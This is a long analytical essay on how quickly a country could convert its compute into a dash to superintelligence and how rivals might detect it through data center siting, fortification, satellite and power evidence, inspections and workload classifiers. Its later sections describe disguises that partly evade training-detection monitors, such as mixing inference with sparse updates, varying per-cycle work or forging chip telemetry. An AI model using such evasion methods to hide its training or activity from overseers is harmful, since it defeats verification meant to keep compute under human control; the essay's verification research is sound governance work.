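The compute needed for human-level AI is hard to estimate. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* starts with the compute needed to train a model whose writing a judge could not tell apart from a person's. This is an upper bound, because equally useful AI might be built with less. To get a best guess, Epoch AI moves its estimates two-sevenths of the way toward 10^25 calculations on a logarithmic scale. This adjustment, a judgment about how far the bound overshoots, reduces an estimate of 10^32 a hundredfold, to 10^30. The method also assumes that today's general approach to AI will continue to work. Superintelligence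 might need much more compute than human-level AI, or only a little more if human-level systems could find better methods themselves.

The last table shows what such uncertainty does to breakout time. It again assumes that compute grows 2.5-fold and software efficiency 3-fold a year.

| Requirement compared with the example | Time with 10% of national compute | Time with 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 2 months | 2 weeks |
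| The same | 9.6 months | 3.5 months |
| 10 times | 22 months | 13 months |
| 100 times | 36 months | 26 months |

Any estimate of a country's breakout time to superintelligence therefore depends mostly on R. A hundredfold error in R would change the length of a dash from 3.5 months to more than two years.

The size of R also affects which capacity matters. With the largest requirement in the table and half of the country's compute, a dash would take 26 months if new chips kept arriving and about 42 months if they stopped. The seized share matters far more than new chips only if R is small enough for a short dash to succeed. A rival that expected a small R would worry about how quickly a government could take over existing data centers, while one that expected a large R would pay more attention to chip factories and power plants.

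Whatever R is, commercial growth shortens the breakout time without any decision by the government. In a year at these rates, the country's compute grows 2.5-fold and each calculation becomes three times as productive. With 10 percent of the national compute, the project in the example would take 9.6 months if it began today and 2.6 months if it began a year later.

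## What the location and protection of data centers reveal

A dash to superintelligence that lasts for months gives rivals time to attack, so a government planning one has reason to put its data centers where rivals would struggle to find or destroy them. Commercial owners often choose similar sites for ordinary business reasons.

### Remote sites

Companies build data centers far from cities mainly because land and power cost less there. *Data Center Warfare*, a June 2026 Modern War Institute article by Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, reports that developers plan to put 67 percent of new American facilities in rural areas, where energy is cheaper. One proposed campus in rural Utah would cover 40,000 acres and have its own gas pipeline and a nine-gigawatt power station. In China, the inland province of Guizhou offers a cool climate, renewable energy and empty space,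 according to The Star's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026).

A remote site also keeps neighbors and journalists away, which would help a secret project. But distance doesn't hide a large building from satellites, and it gives only limited protection from attack. Vogt and Kollars think that a location inside the United States or China deters all but the most aggressive attacks. According to a more pessimistic article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, distance alone no longer keeps any data center safe from long-range precision weapons and cyberattacks.

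Hendrycks and colleagues add a third reason to build in remote places. During the Cold War, the superpowers kept missile silos and command posts away from large cities, a principle called city avoidance. If states did the same with large AI data centers, an attack on one would kill fewer civilians and be less likely to start a wider war.

The objection is that isolating data centers would also make it easier to consider attacking them. Expected civilian deaths have influenced such decisions before. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, its government explained that it had acted before the reactor started up because a later attack could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. If an isolated data center had its own power plant, an attacker wouldn't even have to worry about blacking out a nearby town. Supporters of MAIM may welcome this, since their regime depends on believable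 threats of sabotage. But a government that mistook an ordinary commercial site for part of a dash to superintelligence would also have one less reason to hold back.

If governments followed the advice, a remote site might be a sign of restraint, because its owner would have deliberately left it open to attack. But a rival couldn't tell whether the owner of a desert data center had wanted secrecy, fewer casualties or cheap land.

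### What protection costs

Protecting a data center is more expensive than putting it in a remote location, so protection could be better evidence of intent than remoteness. The purposes in this table are inferences from how data centers operate.

| Feature | Ordinary purpose | Use in a dash | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buried or reinforced halls | Protect data from disasters and war | Survive missile strikes and hide activity | Years of extra construction |
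| Air defense | Stop cheap drones | Stop or delay a preventive attack | About $1 billion for a Patriot missile battery |
| On-site power | Avoid the wait for a grid connection | Keep running if a rival attacks the grid | Spare generators and stored fuel |
| Isolated networks | Protect trade secrets and classified work | Keep out hackers and thieves | Loss of customers who connect over the internet |
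| Military land | Use spare land that soldiers already guard | Keep outsiders away | Greater risk that an enemy treats the site as a military target |

Burial is the slowest form of protection. An ordinary data center cost about $10.7 million per megawatt to build in 2025, according to PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026), so one the size of Colossus 2 would cost about $13 billion, excluding chips. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground could take three to five times as long and push the total cost of a leading project into the hundreds of billions of dollars. The largest sites now take up to two years to build, so a buried one might take six to ten, longer than even the longest dash calculated in the previous section.

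A government would therefore have to start digging long before it decided to break out, and guess how much space it would need. That would be hard to guess because the largest sites are growing so quickly, and Hendrycks and colleagues think fitting ten times as many chips into a finished underground facility would be prohibitively difficult.

The buried data centers that companies own are mostly for storing data. Tencent's data center in Guizhou has more than 30,000 square meters of tunnels inside a hill. Chinese state television reported that its gates met the highest standard of civil air defense (South China Morning Post, *Tencent builds giant bomb shelter in remote Chinese province Guizhou*). The site can hold 300,000 servers, but only one-sixth of them are in the tunnels, where they store the company's most crucial data (China Daily, *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury*,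 2023). In the United States, Semafor's *Corporations dig deeper using bunkers to secure data* describes a builder whose bunkers are modeled on Cold War missile silos and sit 200 feet underground, with concrete walls nine feet thick. Miller (2026), in *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*, still considers such facilities an expensive niche.

Most data centers are protected against intruders but not against drones or missiles, according to Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, which quotes an energy executive asking who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could destroy. Emily Harding, in CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, describes how closely armies now depend on technology companies. According to IMI's *Tech* (2026), a German summary of her argument, she wants the US military to shield those companies' sites worldwide, especially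 their data centers.

The type of air defense around a data center can suggest whether a government is helping to protect it. A company worried about drones would want jammers and short-range guns, while Patriot batteries, which can shoot down aircraft and some ballistic missiles, have to come from a government. Hendrycks and colleagues write, however, that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles.

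On-site power is now too common to be suspicious, but the amount of backup power might be informative. AI companies have been saving money by accepting interruptions in training, so an owner that stores weeks of fuel for a training site is paying for reliability it doesn't commercially need. A 100-megawatt site would burn roughly 2.4 million gallons of diesel in 14 days, and tanks that large would be hard to hide.

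Any AI company has good reason to isolate its network from the internet. Hendrycks and colleagues think that one undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies' AI projects. But isolation is inconvenient for researchers, and an isolated site can't serve the public. Its customers are usually governments. In November 2025, Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for US agencies. The project would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, some of it on classified networks cut off from the internet.

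### Data centers on military land

The US Army is openly inviting companies to build data centers on its bases. In March 2026 it conditionally chose the investment firm Carlyle to develop 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas, and the data center company CyrusOne to develop 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah. The companies would pay for, build and run the data centers, which the Army expected to begin operating in fiscal years 2027 and 2029, according to the Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). An Army spokesperson told Truthout, for *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers*, that the leases would last 50 years and that the Army would take payment in kind instead of cash.

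In November the Army offered land for data centers at nine more bases. Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, reports that the Army will reject any proposal for a data center without a power plant. If the grid fails, the developer must be able to restore power within an hour and maintain it for at least 14 days. New Pentagon rules will also require most bases to be able to operate for three months without outside supplies. A data center on one of these bases could therefore have guards, its own power plant and large fuel reserves simply because it met the Army's conditions.

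A data center might have air defenses nearby. Fort Bliss has long hosted Patriot missile units, which train there and deploy abroad. A foreign analyst who saw launchers a few miles from a huge new data center could easily conclude that they were there to protect it.

A Chinese news report, 李's *以土地换算力* ("Trading land for computing power"), describes the Army's long-term aim as campuses that combine commercial computing, sensitive military data and on-site power. This mix makes it harder for a rival to judge what a site is for. It also puts the commercial tenants at risk. As Defense.info points out, sharing a site becomes a legal liability once the facility contributes meaningfully to military activity.

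Some organizations behind China's data centers also have military connections. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) found that at least 88 of the 856 entities involved in building the country's AI data centers have documented ties to the armed forces, the defense industry or organizations under US sanctions. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, reports that a China Telecom subsidiary with at least four data centers in Xinjiang serves entities that governments have designated as military or intelligence agencies. Neither finding shows that anyone is preparing to build superintelligence quickly, because armies also use data centers for logistics, surveillance and administration.

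### Spreading the chips out

A government could also protect its compute by dividing it among many sites. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) recommends geographic dispersion as a defense for data centers in general. Companies already spread their chips across several sites because no single place has enough power.

Dispersing a dash across many sites would slow communication during the final training run. China opened a research network linking 40 cities in December 2025. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by a data center services company, repeats a claim that the network achieves 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center. If that were true of the largest training runs, a government could disperse a dash with almost no loss of efficiency. A rival would learn little from the dispersal itself, since commercial cloud networks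 also consist of many sites with fast connections.

### How governments read Fordow

Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow is the best-known case of governments treating a protected site as evidence of intent. Iran built it in tunnels under a mountain near Qom, on a Revolutionary Guards base. On September 21, 2009, Iran told the IAEA it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed its location, and President Obama called its size and configuration "inconsistent with a peaceful program," as Crail reports in *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*.

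Iran told inspectors that its main plant at Natanz was under threat of attack and that it wanted a "contingency enrichment plant" so that work could continue after a strike. The IAEA did not accept this as a full answer in its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009). Iran said the project began in 2007, but satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Iran had also been obliged to report the plant as soon as it decided to build it. The agency wrote that the late declaration made it less confident that Iran had no other hidden plants.

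American officials relied heavily on the plant's size, arguing in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009) that 3,000 centrifuges were too few to be commercially useful but the right number for a bomb or two a year. The arithmetic supports them. At 0.9 separative work units (SWU) a year each, 3,000 IR-1s perform 2,700 SWU a year, less than 3 percent of what a large power reactor needs. But enriching reactor-grade uranium for a bomb takes about 1,460 SWU, so the plant could have produced enough material for nearly two bombs a year.

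The fact that Iran's Fordow site was buried was not enough to show what it was for. American intelligence had watched the site for years, but *Public Points for Qom Disclosure*, a set of US talking points, dates to 2009 the information that made officials more confident it was an enrichment plant. There was also disagreement about its size. *Figuring Out Fordow*, from the Federation of American Scientists, argued that Iran's centrifuges performed so poorly that the plant would have been of little use to a weapons program by itself, though it might have been one of several secret plants.

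Later evidence mostly supported the suspicion. Israel seized part of Iran's nuclear archive in 2018. Albright, Pabian and Stricker concluded from it in *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* that Iran had started work on the site by 2002 to make weapons-grade uranium. They also report that when inspectors first visited in October 2009, workers were stripping pipes out of one hall and cutting away rock to enlarge it. Several inspectors suspected that Iran was hurriedly converting the hall from weapons-grade to reactor-grade production. Iran denies this, and Albright and colleagues acknowledge that some evidence contradicts the inspectors.

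Iran's stated fear was also justified. The United States bombed Fordow in June 2025 with 15-tonne bombs, the only ones that weapons analysts had thought might reach it, according to The National (2025). A government may bury a plant because it plans something that would provoke an attack, because it has hostile neighbors, or for both reasons.

### After attacks on data centers

The same inference from protection to intent is weaker for data centers since Iran struck several in the Gulf in 2026. Owners with no interest in superintelligence have begun to discuss bunkers and air defense, and American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) already calls uninterrupted computing a US national security priority.

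A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a government is preparing a dash, and then sees it fortify a data center. Suppose also that 80 percent of governments preparing a dash would do this, compared with 5 percent of other governments. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a dash rises to:

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 46%

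If fear of attack leads 40 percent of the other governments to fortify their data centers as well, the same observation raises the probability to only about 10 percent. These inputs are invented, but the direction of the change doesn't depend on them.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify large data centers, because even rumors of fortification could cause alarm. The superpowers made a similar agreement in 1972 to limit missile defenses. Such an agreement would be harder to reach now that data center owners need protection from drones. States might permit defenses against drones but prohibit deep burial, which owners need only against much heavier weapons. The bombing of Fordow has both strengthened and weakened the case for burial. Asia Times describes China's expansion underground as part of a wider search for protection from precision strikes, but notes that the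 attack also exposed the limits of burial.

### Combinations that are hard to explain

Fordow's size revealed its real purpose because it did not fit the declared one. The size of a large AI data center is rarely suspicious in this way, since companies want clusters as big as any that a dash to superintelligence would use. Analysts would have to look for other features that do not fit a site's supposed business.

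A buried hall containing hundreds of thousands of AI chips would be hard to explain by ordinary commercial or military needs. A company can protect irreplaceable data in a small bunker or copy it to another city. Chips are bulky, hot and outdated within a few years, so insuring them or building a second site above ground would usually be cheaper than burying them. An army might want some AI chips underground for use in wartime, but that would not easily explain enough chips to draw a gigawatt of power.

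A very large cluster with no internet connection and no known customers would also be suspicious. If a million H100 equivalents could earn $2 an hour each, leaving them off the market would cost about $17.5 billion a year. Classified government work could explain some of this capacity, as it does for Amazon's expansion, but an analyst could ask whether the agencies involved had ever needed so much computing.

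Which sites a government protects could also be revealing. The data centers that Iran hit served banks and payment companies, among others. A government worried about similar attacks would presumably defend the sites its economy depends on most. If it put missile batteries around its largest training clusters and left the banks' servers exposed, its choice would need another explanation.

Secrecy would make any of these combinations more suspicious, as it did at Fordow, but military sites are ordinarily secret. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster makes this argument about a complex under construction in southwest Beijing, suggesting that it could conceal a data center for artificial general intelligence, with a nearby lake providing cooling and partly masking the heat. The complex covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows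 signs of underground building. Webster concedes that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, and that the complex probably does serve as a hardened command center. Everything he describes is also consistent with a complex that is only a command center. A gigawatt power supply would be hard to explain that way, because a command center needs only a small fraction of that power.

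## How a rival could tell commerce from a dash

Private companies already do most of what a dash to superintelligence would involve, so a rival that finds a huge data center learns little about its purpose. Political scientists have studied the same ambiguity in other technologies, mainly to explain why governments manage to limit some weapons by treaty but not others.

### Two scales for dual-use technology

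Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe proposed in 2023 that two properties of a technology matter for arms control. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. If military and civilian uses look alike, a treaty needs intrusive inspections to catch cheating. If the technology is also widely used, those inspections expose secrets unrelated to the treaty. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

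"Dual Use Deception" uses 24 technologies that states have used as weapons to test whether arms control is easier when rivals can tell military from civilian uses, or can inspect without learning much about the rest of the armed forces. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet Union launched satellites and missiles with the same boosters from the same sites and refused inspections. By the early 1970s it kept its missiles in silos and launched its space rockets from open pads. American satellites could tell them apart, and the two sides agreed on limits without inspections. Civilian and military enrichment plants are hard to tell apart, but states let inspectors in because a visitor learns little there about the rest of the armed forces. Drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites are among the technologies that meet neither condition. The only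 agreement covering any technology in that group is the Biological Weapons Convention, which nobody can reliably verify.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, because the evidence of a system's purpose would be hidden in its code. Their study left out components and means of production, including compute, so compute's place on the two scales has to be inferred.

A commercial cluster is hard to tell from one meant for a dash on all four features used to judge distinguishability. The two contain the same chips, their developers work in much the same way, their sites look alike, and one developer can take over another's data center without rebuilding it. Civilian and military uses are also highly integrated, because the same clusters can serve businesses, government agencies and armed forces.

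But the hardware is concentrated in relatively few places, and an inspector who only counted the chips at a few dozen large sites would learn far less than one who examined what the chips were doing. A treaty limit on the amount of compute might therefore be about as hard to verify as limits on nuclear material. A limit on the purpose of compute would fall into the dead zone, yet the purpose is what a rival worried about conversion needs to know.

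The prediction is based on only five dead-zone technologies, and governments have not yet seriously tried to negotiate a limit on compute. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could agree to restrict behavior instead of capabilities, but they acknowledge that a victim could then respond only after the damage was done. That might be too late if the damage came from superintelligence.

### What a rival can see from outside

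A rival can collect some evidence without anyone's permission. The delays in this table are rough estimates based on how each kind of evidence would reach an outsider.

| Evidence | What it shows | Likely delay | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | New buildings, cooling equipment and power lines | Days to weeks after work begins | Any large commercial site |
| Thermal images | How hard a site is working | Days | A new product, a rush of customers |
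| Power use | Whether the load is steady or fluctuates | Days with access to meters, months from published statistics | Commercial training, bitcoin mining, factories |
| Chip purchases | Expansion planned for the coming months | Weeks to a few months | A new cloud service, fear of export controls |
| Staff movements | Competing teams working together | Weeks to months | Takeovers, recruitment drives |
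| Worse service for customers | Chips taken from commercial work | Hours to days | Outages, chip shortages |
| Espionage | Decisions and plans | Unpredictable | Deception, plans that nobody carries out |

Satellites are best at showing expansion. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellite imagery can reliably reveal data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. In one test, an image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. The large sites are recognizable by their cooling equipment. A building of about 2,000 square meters can hold 10,000 H100s, but it needs an array of cooling towers that ordinary buildings of its size rarely have. At a tenth of that capacity, the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

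Finding a data center is easier than learning what it does. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that satellite images can even distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. They think thermal images could show whether a site is in use, because chips that run constantly keep the building in a narrow temperature range all day.

Conversion could change how much power data centers use and when, though the buildings would stay the same. A server moved from customer requests to full-time training would probably draw about twice as much power on average. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) compares training to a large, steady industrial load that can last for months, whereas inference power fluctuates with demand. A rival would therefore look for many sites whose consumption rose at about the same time and stopped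 following the daily pattern of customer demand.

The rival would need the utilities' records to see this clearly, and it would probably have to steal them. Even then, the load alone would not identify an AI data center. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that American officials have counted 137 cryptocurrency mines, some drawing up to 500 megawatts, and that smelters and paper mills also run around the clock.

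Chip purchases give earlier warning of expansion, because turning a new order into a working cluster takes six to nine months. Public records show fairly well who owns the chips. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips in one count, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. But a rival cannot learn from ownership alone where the chips are or what they are for.

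Staff movements might reveal more about purpose. Competitors rarely pool their best people, so researchers from several competing companies all moving to one site would be more telling than a halt in publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. A similar silence would reveal less today because AI companies already keep many of their best methods secret.

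A fall in the quality of commercial AI services could be the quickest sign of a large conversion. It is not among the detection methods that Koopmanschap and Barten compiled from eight proposals. A government that wanted half of the country's compute would probably have to take chips that serve customers. Anyone with an ordinary account, including a foreign intelligence officer, could then notice slower answers, higher prices or tighter limits. A smaller project could run without customers noticing, on chips that developers already reserve for research.

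Espionage is the only source in the table that could directly reveal a decision to break out. It may be easier against American companies, because *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls their security remarkably lax. Espionage can also mislead. Before the 2003 invasion, American intelligence agencies had little direct evidence that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had hidden such programs before, so the agencies discounted the lack of evidence and wrongly concluded that the programs continued.

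A covert breakout would be harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents if a government actively hid its chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think underwater or otherwise well-hidden data centers would be hard to find through images and supplier records. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that researchers had not seriously investigated how visible underwater sites would be.

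If one government had all of the million or so untraced chips, they would be only a few percent of the compute the United States is likely to have at the end of 2026, but they could equal about half of what China had at the end of 2025. Hidden chips therefore matter more to an estimate of Chinese capacity than of American capacity, and they matter most if superintelligence needs relatively little compute.

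### The observability objection

MAIM depends on this evidence, because a state can sabotage a rival's dash only if it recognizes it in time. In August 2025 the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers that neither the United States nor China could count on doing so.

Arnold described four problems with monitoring a rival's AI progress. First, chips and data centers are poor measures of progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much and is much harder to see. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials admitted that it had surprised them. Second, progress may come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow. Third, a rival would have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories that work on advanced models, often at several sites each. Fourth, monitoring is provocative, because a spy who measures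 a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

Because of these problems, American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a dash and attack. Or they might miss a new model design and do nothing until China had superintelligence. Arnold feared that each side would be tempted to strike first because it knew the other might strike on poor information.

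Hendrycks and Khoja replied a month later. They accepted that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but argued that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Their proposals, including agreed steps of escalation and mutual inspections, are meant to improve visibility. They also thought rivals would have time to react, because most projections have superintelligence arriving months to years after AI research is fully automated. Like Delaney, they thought a threat could deter without a precise trigger.

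The reply convincingly answers the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but it does less to show that MAIM can work despite the problem. Making one's own society more resilient, as Mazarr proposes, still has some value if a rival's dash goes unnoticed, whereas a threat of sabotage has very little.

Hendrycks and Khoja's preferred red line is also becoming harder to identify. They would consider sabotage justified once a huge fleet of AI systems was designing the next generation without human help, but companies are automating their research gradually. Delaney warns that a country could use "salami-slicing tactics," enlarging its compute and training runs in steps so small that no single one seemed to justify an attack.

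### What inspectors could check

Cooperation would give a rival much better evidence. In the simplest arrangement, each country would declare its large AI data centers and how many chips each contains. Officials could then follow new chips from the factory through packaging to a declared site. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible because so few companies make the chips and their memory. Chips sold before tracking began would be harder to account for, and inspectors would have to find them in a one-time search when the agreement started.

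At the declared sites, cameras could help show that nobody adds or removes chips. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking a building's design during construction, as nuclear inspectors do, to make sure it has no hidden rooms. Chips could report their locations, but Scher and Thiergart think current chips are probably not secure enough to stop owners from faking the reports.

A rival could learn from a chip count how much compute a government could convert, which is the K in the earlier formula for breakout time. To learn whether the government had converted it, inspectors would have to monitor the work the chips were doing. There are several ways to do this, but none is ready for large-scale use.

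One option is to restrict or record the traffic between chips. Large training runs need very fast connections, so an agreement could cap the bandwidth between groups of chips at a level that allows inference but makes training impractical. Inspectors could instead record everything that enters and leaves a cluster and check it later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device for this that neither side would have to take on trust, but the device is so far only a schematic design.

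Developers could also keep records of their training runs. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the declared work on chips they trusted and compare the results. This can expose a false record, but only after the work has been done, and inspectors would need other methods to find undeclared runs.

### Recognizing training by its electricity

The most active research in 2026 has been on classifying work as training or inference. Training updates the model's weights and inference does not, and this difference shows up in the chips' electricity use.

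Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second traces while the chip trained or ran 17 language models or did work unrelated to AI. A classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not encountered.

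They then tried to disguise training as inference. The best disguise mixed ordinary inference with occasional updates to a small set of added weights. The classifier detected it in 48 to 88 percent of cases, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so a government that used them would need longer to complete a dash.

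Chips also measure their own power and temperature, so inspectors would not need the probes. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used such readings to classify undisguised workloads on nine kinds of chip without error. But the most effective disguise cut the detection rate to 43 percent, and an operator who controls the software can forge the readings.

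*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that learned the electrical signature of the work the operator had declared, rather than that of training, and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate per chip, a million chips would produce about 2.7 million false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to combine the signals from many chips before acting on them.

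The method also depends on an initial recording that contains only permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 short stretches of training to the 340 stretches of permitted work used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one form of hidden training completely and raised no alarm.

A single meter for a whole data center would be easier to install and guard than a probe on every chip. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power draw pulses. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tracked this pulse in simulated data. Their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings and raised false alarms in 1 percent of the periods without such a run.

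Varying the amount of work in each cycle was the most effective disguise Kimpson and colleagues found. It hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the detection method still caught 87 percent of the runs. In a small test, the disguise also nearly doubled the compute needed to train a model equally well. Nobody has yet tried the detection method on a real data center, and they note that batteries between the chips and the meter could smooth out the pulse in power draw. Some inference also has a regular rhythm, for example when a company processes a large batch of documents overnight.

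### When inference builds the next model

Even a classifier that perfectly separated training from inference would become less useful each year, because more of the work of improving AI now consists of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many practice problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful behavior more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), it takes most of the time, while the weight updates take much less.

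Chips that generate practice attempts often run the same software as chips that answer customers. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) identifies some differences. The developer decides when the practice problems arrive, the same problems recur, and the model changes after every update. An inspector might detect these patterns, but a developer could generate the attempts at sites that never update a model, where a meter designed to detect training would register nothing.

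Automated research further blurs the line between training and inference. AI systems write code, propose ideas and analyze results through inference, and only their experiments involve training. A government could take over the chips that serve customers, use them to run automated researchers and truthfully declare that they were running inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable basis for rules. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that extra inference can make an existing model more capable, sometimes at a cost comparable to a small training run.

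Inspectors might learn more by checking who receives the results. A commercial service sends its answers to outside customers, while automated researchers mostly send theirs to one another. Devices that record a cluster's traffic could measure how much data leaves the site without revealing what the data contains. A developer could fake customers, though, and companies have commercial reasons to use their own models heavily. The test would therefore be more reliable for detecting a sudden change across many companies than for determining the purpose of any single site.

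### What inspections give away

Better monitoring has a cost that Vaynman had examined in earlier work. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting side gains a military advantage. In their model, a state keeps to an agreement with inspections only if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

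The left side is what the state can expect to lose by cheating. S is the benefit the agreement creates, λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that monitors notice an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The right side is what the state can expect to gain, where G is the advantage of having the new weapon and k is the cost of trying. δ discounts future gains and losses.

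In a dash to superintelligence, the gain from cheating (G) could be enormous and the cost (k) fairly small, because companies have already paid for the chips. Monitoring would therefore have to be very good. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the two sides could always make them thorough enough, however strong the temptation to cheat. Agreements fail when one side needs more thorough inspections than the other can safely allow.

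Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s after it had abandoned its weapons programs, because Saddam Hussein believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow him. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its armed forces for fear of revealing their weaknesses. The great powers did agree to limit battleships, which spies could count without inspections.

An inspector in an AI data center could learn how a company trains its models, or even find a way to steal one. Either could shorten the inspecting country's breakout time. The visit might also show saboteurs where the cooling and power systems were most vulnerable. Power meters seem safer, though Gargiulo and Kulp point out that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights, and even users' text. A meter for the whole site, read a few times a second, should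 reveal much less than a probe on each chip that takes millions of readings a second.

The risk also differs between countries. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less dangerous for a state that has a free press and whose relevant sites belong to civilian firms, since outsiders already know more about the state and the sites hold fewer government secrets. By that standard, the United States could open its data centers more safely than China could, though American companies probably have more valuable methods to lose. Putting commercial data centers on army bases reduces this safety advantage.

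### How often a good alarm would be wrong

Suppose a rival reviews all its evidence once a month, and that a government starts a dash once in 20 years on average, or in one month out of 240. Suppose also that the evidence triggers an alarm in 96 percent of the months when a dash begins and in 1 percent of other months. These are the rates that Kimpson and colleagues achieved for undisguised training, which is much easier to recognize than a dash. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is real is:

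(0.96 × 1/240) / (0.96 × 1/240 + 0.01 × 239/240) ≈ 29%

About seven out of ten alarms would be false because months without a dash far outnumber months with one. The table shows how this share changes under different assumptions.

| False alarms in months without a dash | Chance an alarm is real, one dash in 20 years | Chance an alarm is real, one dash in 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 25% |
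| 1% | 29% | 62% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 94% |

A second indicator helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first one's. If each is as good as the one in the formula, and there is one dash in 20 years, the chance that a double alarm is real rises to 97 percent. But the same innocent event can trigger both. When a company begins an unusually large training run, its power use may rise and its service to customers may slow down in the same week. If half of the first indicator's false alarms also set off the second, that chance falls to 44 percent.

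A frightened government might attack before it was more certain. If it believed that sabotage would stop a dash, a 29 percent chance that one was under way would give it reason to attack, as long as it thought an unanswered dash was at least two and a half times as bad as a mistaken attack. Many governments would probably consider it far worse than that.

Waiting for confirmation also leaves less time to respond. The example project with half of the national compute finished in 3.5 months. With monthly reviews, a rival would notice the project after two weeks on average. If the rival waited for the next review to confirm the alarm, it would have about two months left to act.

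## Whether national compute programs are deliberate hedging

A country can acquire the means to build superintelligence quickly simply because its companies build data centers. Its government is hedging only if it deliberately maintains those means without having decided to start a dash for superintelligence. This distinction matters because a rival will take an ambiguous warning more seriously if it believes the other government has been preparing for a dash.

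### Five tests

The tests in this table adapt Levite's definition of nuclear hedging to compute. The adaptation is an inference, because Levite was writing about nuclear programs.

| Test | Evidence of hedging | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity beyond plausible demand | The government pays to keep chips, halls or power idle | Companies and local officials often overbuild |
| Power to commandeer | Officials have legal orders and plans ready for taking over private data centers | Most states have general emergency powers |
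| Protected research team | A security-cleared team keeps up with the best methods and could lead a project | Governments also need experts to test and buy AI |
| Talk of an option | Leaders say they could build superintelligence if they had to | Politicians use the word loosely |
| Restraint | The government stops short of a dash that it could carry out | The country may lack the chips or the interest |

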